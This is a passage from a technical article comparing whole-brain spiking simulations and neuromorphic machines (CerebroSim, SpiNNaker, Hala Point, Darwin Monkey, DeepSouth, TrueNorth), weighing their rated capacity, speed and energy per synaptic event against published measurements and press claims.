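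They developed a faster way to build a network and route its spikes. They built the macaque model in 55.5 seconds instead of 686, but its simulation speed hardly changed. For the whole of Leonardo, they estimated that creating the neurons and connections would take about 50 seconds and preparing to deliver spikes another 42. The program keeps a record for every synapse, which is why memory matters so much in the projection. The test network had the same kind of random wiring as the one on K, and enlarging it to fill JUPITER would not have made it more like a human cortex.

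The work received wider attention in January 2026. Future Timeline (2026) said that running a model forward in time is only part of the difficulty. But its statement that building large-scale versions had been a huge challenge "until now" makes an estimate sound like a finished network. Golosio and colleagues called JUPITER "upcoming" and labelled their estimated results separately from their simulated ones.

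### CerebroSim on LineShine

By September 2026, Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China had run a network with 86 billion neurons, the standard figure for the human brain, and 100 trillion synapses, the lower of the usual estimates. They used 18,432 nodes (11.2 million processor cores) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network averaged about 1,160 synapses per neuron, around twice as many as the Digital Brain even by that project's higher count.

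Like the Digital Brain, CerebroSim uses integrate-and-fire neurons and takes its wiring probabilities from MRI scans, but its delays vary between connections. The cortex had about 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels, and the other structures had about 70 billion in 1,536 voxels. The largest run also used 18,432 nodes, which suggests that the team chose the division into voxels to suit the computer.

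Because of those delays, a spike due in 75 steps, about the average on LineShine, does not have to cross the machine at once. CerebroSim sends urgent spikes first and passes the others from node to node in bundles. It also sends spikes mainly to the processes that need them, on average about 19,000 of the 295,000. At the sizes the team tested, this made the application 59 to 262 percent faster than standard methods that send every spike everywhere.

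In a second change, CerebroSim assigns every neuron to one thread (a single stream of instructions), and only that thread may change the neuron's input. Otherwise, two cores within the same process could add input to the same neuron at the same moment and corrupt each other's results. Programs usually prevent this by making one core wait.

The program scaled well. When the team ran the same whole-brain network on four times as many nodes, going from 4,608 to 18,432, the speedup was 94 percent of the ideal. When it enlarged the network along with the machine, starting from 144 nodes, efficiency was 91 percent for the simulation itself and 77 percent including setup and finishing time.

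#### Speed without a slow-down factor

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1 percent of the theoretical peak of its 18,432 nodes (2.22 exaflop/s, at about 120.6 teraflop/s per node). Such a low share is normal for a spiking network.

The team reports about 2,900 seconds of computation but not how much brain time the program simulated, so the slow-down factor is unknown. It would be about 2,900, worse than K's in 2013, if the program simulated one second of brain activity, but about 29 if it simulated 100 seconds, which would make CerebroSim more than twice as fast as the Digital Brain. Readers would also need the simulated time to convert the total of about 7 × 10^19 operations into operations per second of brain activity.

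#### Stored or recomputed?

CerebroSim can store its synapses or recompute them. Either way, it saves memory by having each process index only the sending neurons that have targets in that process, instead of every neuron in the brain. This addresses the problem seen on K, where directories filled much of the memory. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78 percent of the brain's regions, the shorter index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the original. Recomputing the synapses as well reduced it to 21.8 percent.

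Feng and colleagues do not state whether the record run stored its synapses. The whole-brain network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.65 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. All 18,432 nodes together have 106 bytes per synapse. Each synapse record on K took up at most 24 bytes, so LineShine had room to store every synapse. Some of the team's speed tests used a stored list, but those tests covered one part of the program and do not show whether the largest run used one too.

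The synapses were static, so the choice would not affect what the network could do. The team left out learning because it thought the biological evidence was too weak to set the learning parameters across a whole brain. Learning would require stored weights. If each synapse took as much memory as it did on K, the nodes in the record run could hold 10^14 learning synapses but not 10^15.

#### What the team checked against biology

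The biological evidence in the paper is slight. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels of the somatosensory cortex, about one in 15 million of the model's neurons, in two plots representing a normal brain and a brain with epilepsy. In the epilepsy plot, the excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters and the inhibitory neurons follow them less closely.

The researchers say these patterns are consistent with a disturbed balance between excitation and inhibition, but they do not compare them with recordings from patients or healthy people. Such a small sample also can't show whether distant regions of the model interact as they do in a brain, which is the main scientific reason for simulating the whole brain. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals, and hope that better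 models of the link between neural activity and blood flow will reduce it.

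## Rated capacity and networks actually run: SpiNNaker and later neuromorphic machines

Feng and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion neurons on LineShine. Builders of neuromorphic machines, which are computers designed to run spiking networks, often announce a rated capacity instead. This is the number of neurons a machine is designed to hold, whether or not anyone has run a network that large. SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, is rated for a billion neurons. Researchers have measured how many of its chips a realistic piece of cortex needs, which makes it a good test of what such a rating means.

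### How SpiNNaker delivers a spike

SpiNNaker has many small, slow processors. Each chip has 18 ARM cores running at 200 megahertz, according to *sPyNNaker* (Rhodes, Bogdan and colleagues, 2018). Each core has 96 kilobytes of its own memory, and the 18 cores share another 128 megabytes. *Neuromorphic Sentiment Analysis Using Spiking Neural Networks* reports that the full machine has 57,600 chips, with 1,036,800 cores and just over 7 terabytes of shared memory in total.

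A spike travels through the machine in four steps:

1. A core updates its neurons at regular intervals. When one of them fires, the core sends out a packet of 40 bits. Eight are control bits, and the other 32 are a key that identifies the neuron. The packet contains no weights and no list of targets.
2. A router on each chip looks up the key in a table and copies the packet to the neighbouring chips and local cores listed there.
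3. A core that receives the packet uses the key to find the firing neuron's synapses in the chip's shared memory, and copies them into its own memory.
4. Each synapse takes up 32 bits, which give the target neuron, the delay, the type of synapse and the weight. The core adds the weight to the target's input for the right time step.

SpiNNaker's routers can send each spike separately, whereas programs such as CerebroSim have to bundle spikes into larger messages. Each SpiNNaker core also follows its own timer, while the K computer's processors waited for one another after every exchange. A core that falls behind can discard spikes to keep up.

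### How the designers arrived at a billion neurons

Rhodes and colleagues explain that the designers chose the size of the machine by estimating the work its synapses would need. They assumed a billion neurons, each with 1,000 synapses and an average firing rate of 10 hertz. One second of activity then contains

$$10^9 \times 10^3 \times 10 = 10^{13} \text{ synaptic events}$$

SpiNNaker's designers allowed 20 instructions per event, which came to 2 × 10^14 instructions per second across the whole machine. A 200-megahertz core executes about 2 × 10^8 instructions per second, so the machine needed a million cores, each simulating 1,000 neurons.

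The memory is also sufficient under these assumptions, since a trillion synapses at 4 bytes each take up 4 terabytes. But two of the 18 cores on each chip handle loading and control, which leaves about 920,000 for the network. The calculation also leaves out the work of updating the neurons, and SpiNNaker normally reaches real time only with time steps of 1 millisecond. *Structural Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Many-Core Neuromorphic System* therefore describes a core only as "theoretically capable" of simulating 1,000 neurons.

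### The million-core announcement

The University of Manchester switched on the million-core SpiNNaker machine on 2 November 2018, after more than ten years of construction and £15 million of funding. The university's *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time* described it as "designed and built to work in the same way a human brain does". According to the announcement, its creators "eventually aim" to model a billion neurons, or 1 percent of the scale of the human brain. That target equals the neuron count of ten mouse brains, which the announcement put at about 100 million neurons each.

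The figure of 1 percent is reasonable for neurons but ten times too high for synapses. According to the announcement, the human brain has a quadrillion synapses (10^15). SpiNNaker's designers had planned for a trillion, or 0.1 percent of that number.

The largest network the announcement mentioned was a model of a piece of cortex with 80,000 neurons, 1/12,500 of the billion. The announcement listed this model among examples of real-time processing, but in the results published that May, the model had run 20 times slower than real time.

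### A square millimetre of cortex

That model, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014, has become a standard test for brain simulators. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of sensory cortex's surface with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers and about 0.3 billion synapses. The connection probabilities between neuron types come from anatomical and physiological studies. A constant current or random spikes replace the input from neurons outside the patch.

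Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, ran the patch on SpiNNaker and with NEST on an ordinary computer cluster. The patch took up 1,934 cores on 217 SpiNNaker chips, with 80 neurons on each neuron core. The two systems produced very similar firing patterns, but SpiNNaker was much slower than NEST, which at its fastest ran the patch 3 times slower than real time.

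Van Albada and colleagues attributed SpiNNaker's slowness mainly to two differences between the model and what the machine was designed to run. The model needed time steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond, and its neurons had close to 10,000 synapses each, counting the background input, instead of 1,000. They calculated that these differences should slow the simulation by a factor of 10, and overheads doubled that to 20.

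Their calculation doesn't explain why a core had trouble with only 80 neurons when the designers had planned for 1,000. Much of the trouble came from the work a core must do for every packet it receives, even if the packet affects only one of its neurons. The patch produces about 250 spikes per millisecond, and the software sent them all to every receiving core. Later measurements suggest that each spike took at least 5 microseconds to handle, so a core would have needed about 1.3 milliseconds to process the spikes from each millisecond of activity, too long to keep up with real time however few neurons it simulated. Random background spikes and long delays added more packets.

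Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, solved this problem by dividing the work for each group of 64 neurons among four or five cores. One core updated the neurons, two received excitatory spikes, and one received inhibitory spikes. If the model used random background spikes, a fifth core generated them and passed them on through shared memory rather than as packets. The receiving cores also had room for longer delays, so spikes no longer had to pass through separate delay cores.

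With these changes, SpiNNaker became the first system to run the patch in real time. To keep up, a core discarded any spikes it had not processed by the end of a step. The simulation lost 0.8 percent of its synaptic events with random background input and 3 percent with constant input, but its firing statistics still matched NEST's well.

Knight and Nowotny (2018) had meanwhile run the patch on single graphics processors, in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed*. Even a cheap gaming card was faster than SpiNNaker had been in its first result. They also noted that the earlier version took about 10 hours to prepare and load onto SpiNNaker, for a test that simulated 10 seconds of activity.

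| System | Hardware used | Slow-down factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, most efficient setting | 3 cluster nodes | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 217 chips | 20 | 5.9 |
| Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor | 1 | 2.2 | 0.47 (estimate) |
| Jetson TX2, a small graphics processor for robots | 1 | about 25 | 0.30 |
| SpiNNaker, 2019, constant background input | 318 chips | 1 | 0.60 |
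| SpiNNaker, 2019, random background input | 404 chips | 1 | 0.63 |

SpiNNaker's energy use fell by about 90 percent between the two versions on the same hardware. Much of the saving came from finishing sooner, because the machine uses a lot of power even when idle. In the 2019 runs, the boards would have used about 70 to 75 percent as much energy if they had been switched on for the same time without simulating anything.

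Rhodes and colleagues cautioned that the graphics processors' results depended on the whole patch fitting in one processor's memory. A larger network would need several processors exchanging spikes, which SpiNNaker was already doing across many boards.

### How much cortex would fit on the full machine

If one patch needs 318 chips to run in real time, SpiNNaker's 57,600 chips could run 181 patches, or 14 million neurons in total. With random background input, each patch needs 404 chips, so the machine could run 142 patches, or 11 million neurons. These totals are 1.4 and 1.1 percent of the rated billion neurons. The announcement's target was ten mouse brains, but at the measured density SpiNNaker would hold roughly as many neurons as one mouse cortex.

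Memory does not explain the shortfall. The patch's synapses take up about 1.2 gigabytes, so the machine's memory could hold about 6,100 patches, or 470 million neurons.

The wide spread of synaptic events is a bigger problem than their number. The designers allowed for 10,000 events per neuron per second. Neurons in the patch have more synapses than the designers assumed but fire less often, so they receive about 12,000, leaving aside background input. Each neuron has about 3,900 targets within the patch, scattered over some 1,200 groups of 64 neurons, so a spike reaches an average of only three neurons in each group. The fixed processing for each packet is therefore divided among three synaptic events. The designers' figure of 20 instructions per event would be realistic only if each packet reached many neurons on the same core.

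SpiNNaker comes much closer to its rated capacity with networks that suit it better. Van Albada and colleagues cite an earlier test that ran up to 250,000 integrate-and-fire neurons on one 48-chip board in 1-millisecond steps. At that density, the full machine would hold 300 million neurons.

Learning reduces the number of neurons each core can simulate. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* reports that with 8,000 synapses per neuron and a standard learning rule, a core could simulate only about 30 neurons in real time. With a more complicated rule, in which a chemical signal similar to dopamine also affects learning, the number fell to 15. At those rates, the full machine would hold about 28 million neurons with the standard rule and 14 million with the more complicated one.

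These totals are extrapolations, and they could be too low because better software might fit more neurons on each chip. In 2018 van Albada and colleagues hoped to run the patch in real time on about half a board, which would allow 2,400 patches and 185 million neurons. The 2019 version needed 13 times as many chips. The totals could also be too high, since 181 separate patches are easier to run than one connected piece of cortex. In a connected network, real spikes from other patches would replace much of the background input, and the cores would have to receive them all. Rhodes and colleagues expected larger networks to run in real time too, but their test used less than 1 percent of the full machine.

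### The builders' case for capacity

Furber, the computer engineer who conceived SpiNNaker, said the project had always aimed for a million cores to model the brain in real time. A robot's controller has to keep up with the world around it, and *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (Albers, Pronold and colleagues, 2021) calls real-time performance a prerequisite for such uses. The Manchester group used SpiNNaker to guide a robot that moved towards some objects and ignored others.

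Real-time speed also makes long experiments practical. Rhodes and colleagues simulated the patch for 12 hours at a time. The K computer's simulation ran 2,400 times slower than real time, so simulating 12 hours at that rate would take more than three years, although K's network was more than 20,000 times as large.

SpiNNaker was also designed to use little energy. Van Albada and colleagues estimate that it draws about 1 watt for each busy chip plus 12 watts for each board, or 72 kilowatts for the full machine, excluding cooling. IBM's Dawn drew about 20 times as much. SpiNNaker's builders had argued that conventional supercomputers would need far too much power. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate that IBM's proposed real-time simulation of a human cortex would need about 10 gigawatts on such machines.

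Rated capacity is also a fair engineering measure. Designers must decide how many cores to build before anyone has written the networks that will run on them, and SpiNNaker's designers published the assumptions behind their decision. The size of the largest network run so far depends partly on what researchers have wanted to simulate and how good the software is. Software changes alone made SpiNNaker 20 times faster on the cortical patch, so the 2018 result was not the limit of the hardware.

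A measured result can also mislead if the software was tailored to the network tested. Rhodes and colleagues simplified their program by relying on particular features of the patch, such as there being only one set of connections from any population to another. Albers and colleagues warn that developers who test with a single network may improve their software for that network and make it worse for others.

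A capacity figure is only meaningful with the conditions for reaching it. "A billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, updated every millisecond" is a useful description of SpiNNaker because it includes those conditions. If the machine is described only as "one percent of a human brain", readers will assume the neurons are as densely connected as a brain's.

### SpiNNaker2, Hala Point and Darwin Monkey

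SpiNNaker2, which Manchester developed with the Dresden University of Technology, keeps the same basic design. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* reports that its chip has 144 cores, eight times as many as the original, and dedicated circuits for functions such as exponentials and logarithms. The chip can also run ordinary artificial neural networks. Knight and Nowotny report that SpiNNaker2's designers were aiming for a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency. More cores raise each chip's rated capacity, but how many cortical neurons fit will still depend on the resources needed to deliver their spikes.

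Two other machines are rated for far fewer synapses per neuron than SpiNNaker. The last column of the table shows how many neurons each machine could hold if its neurons had about 3,900 synapses each, as in the cortical patch. This assumes that the machine could use all its rated synapses.

| Machine | Rated neurons | Rated synapses | Synapses per neuron | Comparison | Neurons at the patch's density |
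|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1 percent of a human brain | 257 million |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | An owl's brain | 33 million |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | A macaque's brain | about 26 million |

This measure reverses the order, and the machine with the most neurons can hold the least cortex. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, since at its measured speed SpiNNaker could run only about a twentieth of the 257 million. Knight and Nowotny explain more generally that when a chip has fixed numbers of neuron and synapse circuits, whichever runs out first limits the size of the network.

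Intel built Hala Point from its Loihi 2 chips and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in early 2024. It is about the size of a microwave oven and uses at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel. The company claimed only that its "neuron capacity" was roughly equivalent to that of an owl brain. eeNews Europe's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world’s largest neuromorphic computing system* says the machine is "not intended for neuroscience modeling". Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* says it is for research on large-scale brain-based computing.

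eeNews Europe also reports that Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. This may be a calculation rather than the result of a timed run. The machine's rated speed is 240 trillion neuron operations per second. If each neuron needs 10,000 updates per second of brain time, as it does with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, dividing the rated speed by the updates needed gives a factor of 21.

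Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey in August 2025. It has 960 Darwin 3 chips and typically uses about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The university emphasized in its announcement, *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), that it was the first such machine to pass two billion neurons using a dedicated neuromorphic chip. The team has used it for several AI applications.

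The comparison with a macaque grew stronger as it spread. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Brain-like computer could shake-up future of AI*, the developers said the neuron count "approaches that of a macaque". Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* called the machine roughly on par with a macaque's "neural structure". insideHPC wrote that the machine's engineers say it can mimic the workings of a monkey's brain.

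Darwin Monkey's two billion neurons are a third of the 6 billion in a macaque's whole brain, though slightly more than the roughly 1.7 billion in its cortex. Its 100 billion synapses are much further from a match. The macaque model that Golosio and colleagues ran needed 24 billion synapses to represent only a square millimetre of each visual area, so Darwin Monkey has enough synapses for about four copies of that model.

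### DeepSouth and the human brain's operations per second

Western Sydney University rated its machine, DeepSouth, by speed instead of size. While the machine was still under construction, the university's *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built* gave its speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which the university described as "rivalling" the human brain's estimated rate. The Decoder's *DeepSouth supercomputer to simulate neural networks on a brain scale from 2024* reports that the machine uses off-the-shelf FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

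If one operation is one synaptic event, the brain's rate is its number of synapses multiplied by its average firing rate. DeepSouth's figure matches a brain with 10^14 synapses and a firing rate of 2.3 hertz, but the brain may have up to ten times as many synapses, and its firing rate is also uncertain. Van Albada and colleagues cite cortical firing rates of 4 hertz and, from recordings that better detect quiet neurons, 0.1 hertz. The brain's total could therefore be from 10^13 to 4 × 10^15 events per second. DeepSouth's rated speed would be 23 times the lowest estimate and about 6 percent of the highest.

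How a machine compares with a brain also depends on the measure. Hala Point is rated at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, two-thirds more than DeepSouth. If their operations are comparable, Hala Point, which has the neuron capacity of an owl's brain, is faster than DeepSouth, which was announced as rivalling a human brain. The speed rating also leaves out the memory needed to store the human brain's synapses, at least 100 terabytes. DeepSouth could avoid storing them by recomputing fixed connections, as Izhikevich probably did, but it would need the memory if every synapse could learn.

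## Energy per synaptic event: TrueNorth and the 20-watt comparison

IBM's TrueNorth chip became famous for its low energy use. It drew about 70 milliwatts and could perform 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, according to *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (Modha, 2014). The human brain uses about 20 watts, a natural benchmark for the power that a brain-scale system of these chips would need.

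The chip was developed under SyNAPSE, the DARPA programme that had also supported IBM's cat-scale simulation. The programme's ultimate goal was a machine with 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Wong and colleagues link the synapse target to two textbook estimates of the human brain's synapse count, 0.6 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^14. By 2014 DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's part of the programme, according to Scientific American's *Brain Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*.

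The goal implies 10,000 synapses per neuron, but TrueNorth has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, or only 256 per neuron. Markoff (2014), in *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says*, described its million neurons as "about as complex as the brain of a bee". A bee does have roughly a million neurons, but the count doesn't measure their complexity. Modha was more careful, writing that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here".

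### What one core does in a millisecond

TrueNorth consists of 4,096 identical cores. Each has 256 input lines, which IBM calls axons, and 256 neurons. A grid called a crossbar has one crossing for every pair of axon and neuron, and each crossing stores a single bit that turns the connection on or off. The chip normally works in steps of 1 millisecond. *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) describes the order of work within a step, and Portside's *IBM Researchers Make A Chip Full of Artificial Neurons* explains how a spike leaves the core:

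1. The core checks which of its axons have a spike due in this step.
2. Wherever such an axon connects to a neuron, the core adds a weight to that neuron's running total, called its potential.
3. Each neuron applies its leak, a fixed change to the potential.
4. A neuron whose potential exceeds its threshold fires and resets.
5. The core looks up the neuron's destination, which is one axon on one core, and sends a packet that hops from core to core until it arrives.

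For neuron $j$, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$V_j(t) = V_j(t-1) + \sum_{i=1}^{256} A_i(t)\, w_{ij}\, s_j^{G_i} - \lambda_j$$

where $V_j$ is the potential and $\lambda_j$ the leak. *TrueHappiness* (2016), a study that used the chip to recognize emotions, defines the other terms. $A_i(t)$ is 1 if axon $i$ has a spike and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_{ij}$ is the bit at the crossing. $G_i$ is the axon's type, a number from 1 to 4, and $s_j^{G_i}$ is the weight that neuron $j$ assigns to that type.

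A neuron therefore has only four weights for its 256 possible inputs. Suppose the weights for types 1 to 4 are 3, 1, −2 and −5, and spikes arrive on two connected axons of type 1 and one of type 3. The potential rises by 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and a leak of 1 reduces the gain to 3. An axon has the same type for every neuron on the core, so the same inputs can't be grouped differently for different neurons.

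This arrangement saves memory. Each core has 12.75 kilobytes of it, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), a review of such chips. That is 1.6 bits for each of the core's 65,536 synapses, even counting the neurons' settings and addresses. IBM's cat-scale simulations used 16 bytes per synapse, 80 times as much. TrueNorth's data is small enough to fit beside the circuits that need it, so the core avoids the long waits for memory that slowed the K computer.

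The crossbar also reduces traffic, because one packet can reach up to 256 neurons. But each neuron can send to only one axon, so a neuron with more than 256 targets needs other neurons to repeat its spikes. The synapses can't learn on the chip, although Modha hoped that those in later versions would be able to.

### What counts as a synaptic operation

TrueNorth's version of a synaptic event is the synaptic operation, which adds one weight to one neuron's potential when a spike arrives at a connected crossing. *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020), which reproduces the circuit on a reconfigurable chip, shows that the operation selects one of the four weights and adds it without any multiplication.

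A floating-point operation adds or multiplies two numbers that usually have 16 to 64 bits each. It has no fixed equivalent in synaptic operations, because the conversion depends on which machine has to emulate the other. For example, TrueNorth can multiply an input by a weight, each with 16 possible values, by sending the input to four axons of different types. If the neuron's weights for these types are 1, 2, 4 and −8, turning the four connections on or off can produce any whole-number weight from −8 to 7. The number of spikes, from 0 to 15, can represent the input's value. The multiplication then takes up to 60 synaptic operations and uses four physical synapses in place of one.

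An ordinary processor needs several instructions to imitate one synaptic operation, because it has to find the synapse and the target neuron as well as add the weight. SpiNNaker's designers allowed 20 instructions for this.

When a spike reaches a biological synapse, its effect depends on that synapse's own changing strength, its reliability and its place on the dendrite. TrueNorth models only the spike's arrival and a rough approximation of the synapse's strength.

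### Energy per operation

The energy per synaptic operation is the inverse of the chip's efficiency:

$$\frac{1 \text{ joule}}{46 \times 10^9} \approx 22 \times 10^{-12} \text{ joules}$$

or 22 picojoules. The 2019 review gives 26 picojoules, perhaps for a different test network. Power also varied with the network, and Cassidy, Alvarez-Icaza and colleagues reported 65 milliwatts at a conference in 2014.

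The figure of 46 billion operations per second is for each watt, so a chip drawing 70 milliwatts does about 3.2 billion per second. At that rate, if every connection were on, each synapse would receive about 12 spikes per second. A quieter network would use more energy per operation, because the neurons still apply their leak at every step.

SpiNNaker used at best 0.60 microjoules per synaptic event when simulating the square millimetre of cortex, about 27,000 times TrueNorth's figure. But TrueNorth's neurons have a fifteenth as many inputs as the neurons in that patch and update a tenth as often, so the two figures come from very different workloads.

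IBM and its partners at Cornell University also compared the chip with other hardware running the same networks. Portside reports that TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy than a conventional processor and over 700 times less than specialized hardware. The comparison is a fair measure of the energy needed to run TrueNorth's networks, but it is less informative about the energy needed for a task such as recognizing a car, because a conventional processor could use another method instead of simulating crossbars.

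The brain still uses less energy per synaptic event. Dividing 20 watts by the estimated 10^13 to 4 × 10^15 events per second gives between 2 and 0.005 picojoules per event, so TrueNorth uses roughly 10 to 4,000 times as much. These figures overstate the brain's energy per event, since the 20 watts also power everything else its cells do.

### Scaling the chip to a human brain

The power needed by a brain-sized set of chips would depend on whether it has to match the brain's number of neurons or its number of synapses. The table assumes that each chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and draws 70 milliwatts. The last column instead uses about 1 watt per chip, based on IBM's plan for a rack of 4,096 chips, which Modha expected to draw about 4 kilowatts.

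| What the chips match | Chips needed | Power of the chips alone | Multiple of 20 watts | Power at 1 watt per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 86,000 | 6 kW | 300 | 86 kW |
| 10^14 synapses | 390,000 | 27 kW | 1,400 | 390 kW |
| 10^15 synapses | 3.9 million | 270 kW | 14,000 | 3.9 MW |

Matching the brain's neuron count appears to need the least power because it leaves out most of the connections. The 86,000 chips would have 2.2 × 10^13 synapses, about a fifth of the lower estimate for the brain, 10^14. Enough chips to reach that estimate would have 390 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the brain has.

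The chips account for only about 7 percent of the planned rack's power. The rest presumably goes to power supplies, links between chips and other supporting electronics. Even the last column leaves out the links between racks, and a machine of nearly a thousand racks would have to carry many more spikes than a single rack. No column includes learning, finer weights or extra neurons to repeat spikes, all of which would raise the total.

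These calculations assume that one TrueNorth synapse can stand in for one biological synapse. The power estimate rises in proportion if each biological synapse needs several TrueNorth synapses, and falls if fewer connections could do the brain's useful work. The totals are for the power a very large TrueNorth system would use, and comparing them with the brain's 20 watts doesn't show whether such a system would do what a brain does.

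### 530 billion neurons on Sequoia

IBM had simulated a system of roughly this size two years before the chip appeared. Its program Compass reproduces the behaviour of TrueNorth's cores spike for spike, so engineers could test designs and write software before they had hardware. In October 2012 the group ran Compass on Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore with 1.57 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory.

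Wong and colleagues reported a simulation of 2.084 billion TrueNorth cores, with 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10^14 synapses. The network ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Each test covered 500 steps of 1 millisecond, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes. The group divided the network into 77 regions, with links between regions based on the macaque brain and random links within each region.

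The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but Wong and colleagues wrote that "we have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain". They described it as a simulation of a new computer design at DARPA's target scale of 10^14 synapses. The neurons and synapses were mathematical abstractions, chosen to make the hardware useful and cheap to build.

Compass reached such a large neuron count mainly by giving each neuron fewer synapses. By IBM's earlier memory formula, with 16 bytes per synapse and 10,000 synapses per neuron, as in one of the cat-scale simulations, Sequoia could have held about 10 billion neurons. Compass simulated more than 50 times as many. Reducing the synapses per neuron from 10,000 to 256 accounts for a factor of 39, and using less memory per synapse accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. At 10,000 synapses per neuron,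 the same total number of synapses would have been enough for only 13.7 billion neurons, fewer than in most counts of the human cortex.

The group's previous Compass run, described in *SC2012 Compass* (Robert Preissl and colleagues, 2012), shows the same imbalance. Its 65 billion neurons were three times the number in the human cortex, but its 16 trillion synapses were only 8% of the cortex's total.

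Compass therefore passed the human neuron count seven years before IBM's forecast date of 2019, but it did not achieve the near real-time cortex that IBM had forecast. The Sequoia network had about 60 percent of the synapses IBM assigned to the human cortex and ran far slower than real time. Its synapses had no learning rule, and its time steps were ten times as long as those in the cat-scale simulations.

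Modha later used the Sequoia run to compare computers with the brain, writing that a hypothetical computer would need 12 gigawatts to run the simulation in real time, while the brain needs 20 watts. He appears to have calculated the 12 gigawatts by multiplying Sequoia's power, nearly 8 megawatts, by the slow-down factor.

But the 12 gigawatts are the power needed to simulate TrueNorth on a Blue Gene computer. About 509,000 TrueNorth chips could hold the same network and run it in real time. At 1 watt each, they would draw half a megawatt, 24,000 times less. So most of the apparent gap between computer and brain came from running the network on poorly suited hardware.

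### LeCun's criticism and the trained networks

The strongest public criticism of the chip was about what it could do on so little power. In IBM's demonstration, TrueNorth identified pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks in 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames per second, using 63 milliwatts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, wrote to journalists that "the performance is not what it seems". According to Markoff, LeCun considered the test inadequate and said that it "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He thought specialized neural-network chips might be useful but was sceptical of IBM's design.

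Terrence Sejnowski, the neuroscientist who had earlier suggested comparing IBM's and Blue Brain's models, told Markoff that TrueNorth was "like the first transistor". He expected it to need many generations before it could compete, but thought the design could eventually bring neural networks to mobile phones and that graphics processors never would.

A listener at one of LeCun's talks reported in *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) that LeCun had repeated the criticism that year, faulting spiking approaches such as TrueNorth for not doing well on standard datasets. The listener replied that LeCun's own convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns throughout an image, had also failed to win benchmarks for two decades.

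TrueNorth's coarse weights made it hard to get good results. Engineers normally train a neural network with weights that can take almost any value, then must convert it to on-off connections and four integers per neuron. One method treats each trained weight as a probability and uses random numbers to decide whether the connection is on. *A New Learning Method for Inference Accuracy, Core Occupation, and Performance Co-optimization* (2016) explains that this rounding inevitably reduces accuracy. Averaging several copies of the network can recover some of the lost accuracy, but uses more cores and therefore more energy.

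IBM responded by taking the chip's limits into account during training. In a September 2016 guest post for Modha, Steven Esser announced convolutional networks with nearly state-of-the-art accuracy on eight datasets. The networks processed 1,200 to 2,600 frames per second using 25 to 275 milliwatts, or less than a quarter of a millijoule per frame. The street video had taken about 2 millijoules per frame, though its frames were probably much larger.

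These results largely answered LeCun's complaint about standard datasets, but William Dally, chief scientist at the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, still disputed the energy savings. In IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, he said in 2017 that TrueNorth's demonstrations used an early, less accurate kind of deep learning, and that its energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Dally worked for a competitor, and the article gives no measurements to support his claims. But energy comparisons should account for accuracy, as he argued, because a network can save a lot of energy by accepting a few more mistakes.

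TrueNorth had more than 130 users at over 40 universities and research centres by late 2016. Brian Van Essen, whose group at Lawrence Livermore used the chip, told IEEE Spectrum that choosing a suitable network and moving it to TrueNorth was still "a challenge". SpiNNaker's Steve Furber said the whole neuromorphic field had no compelling high-volume application in which its hardware beat the alternative.

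### What NorthPole kept and dropped

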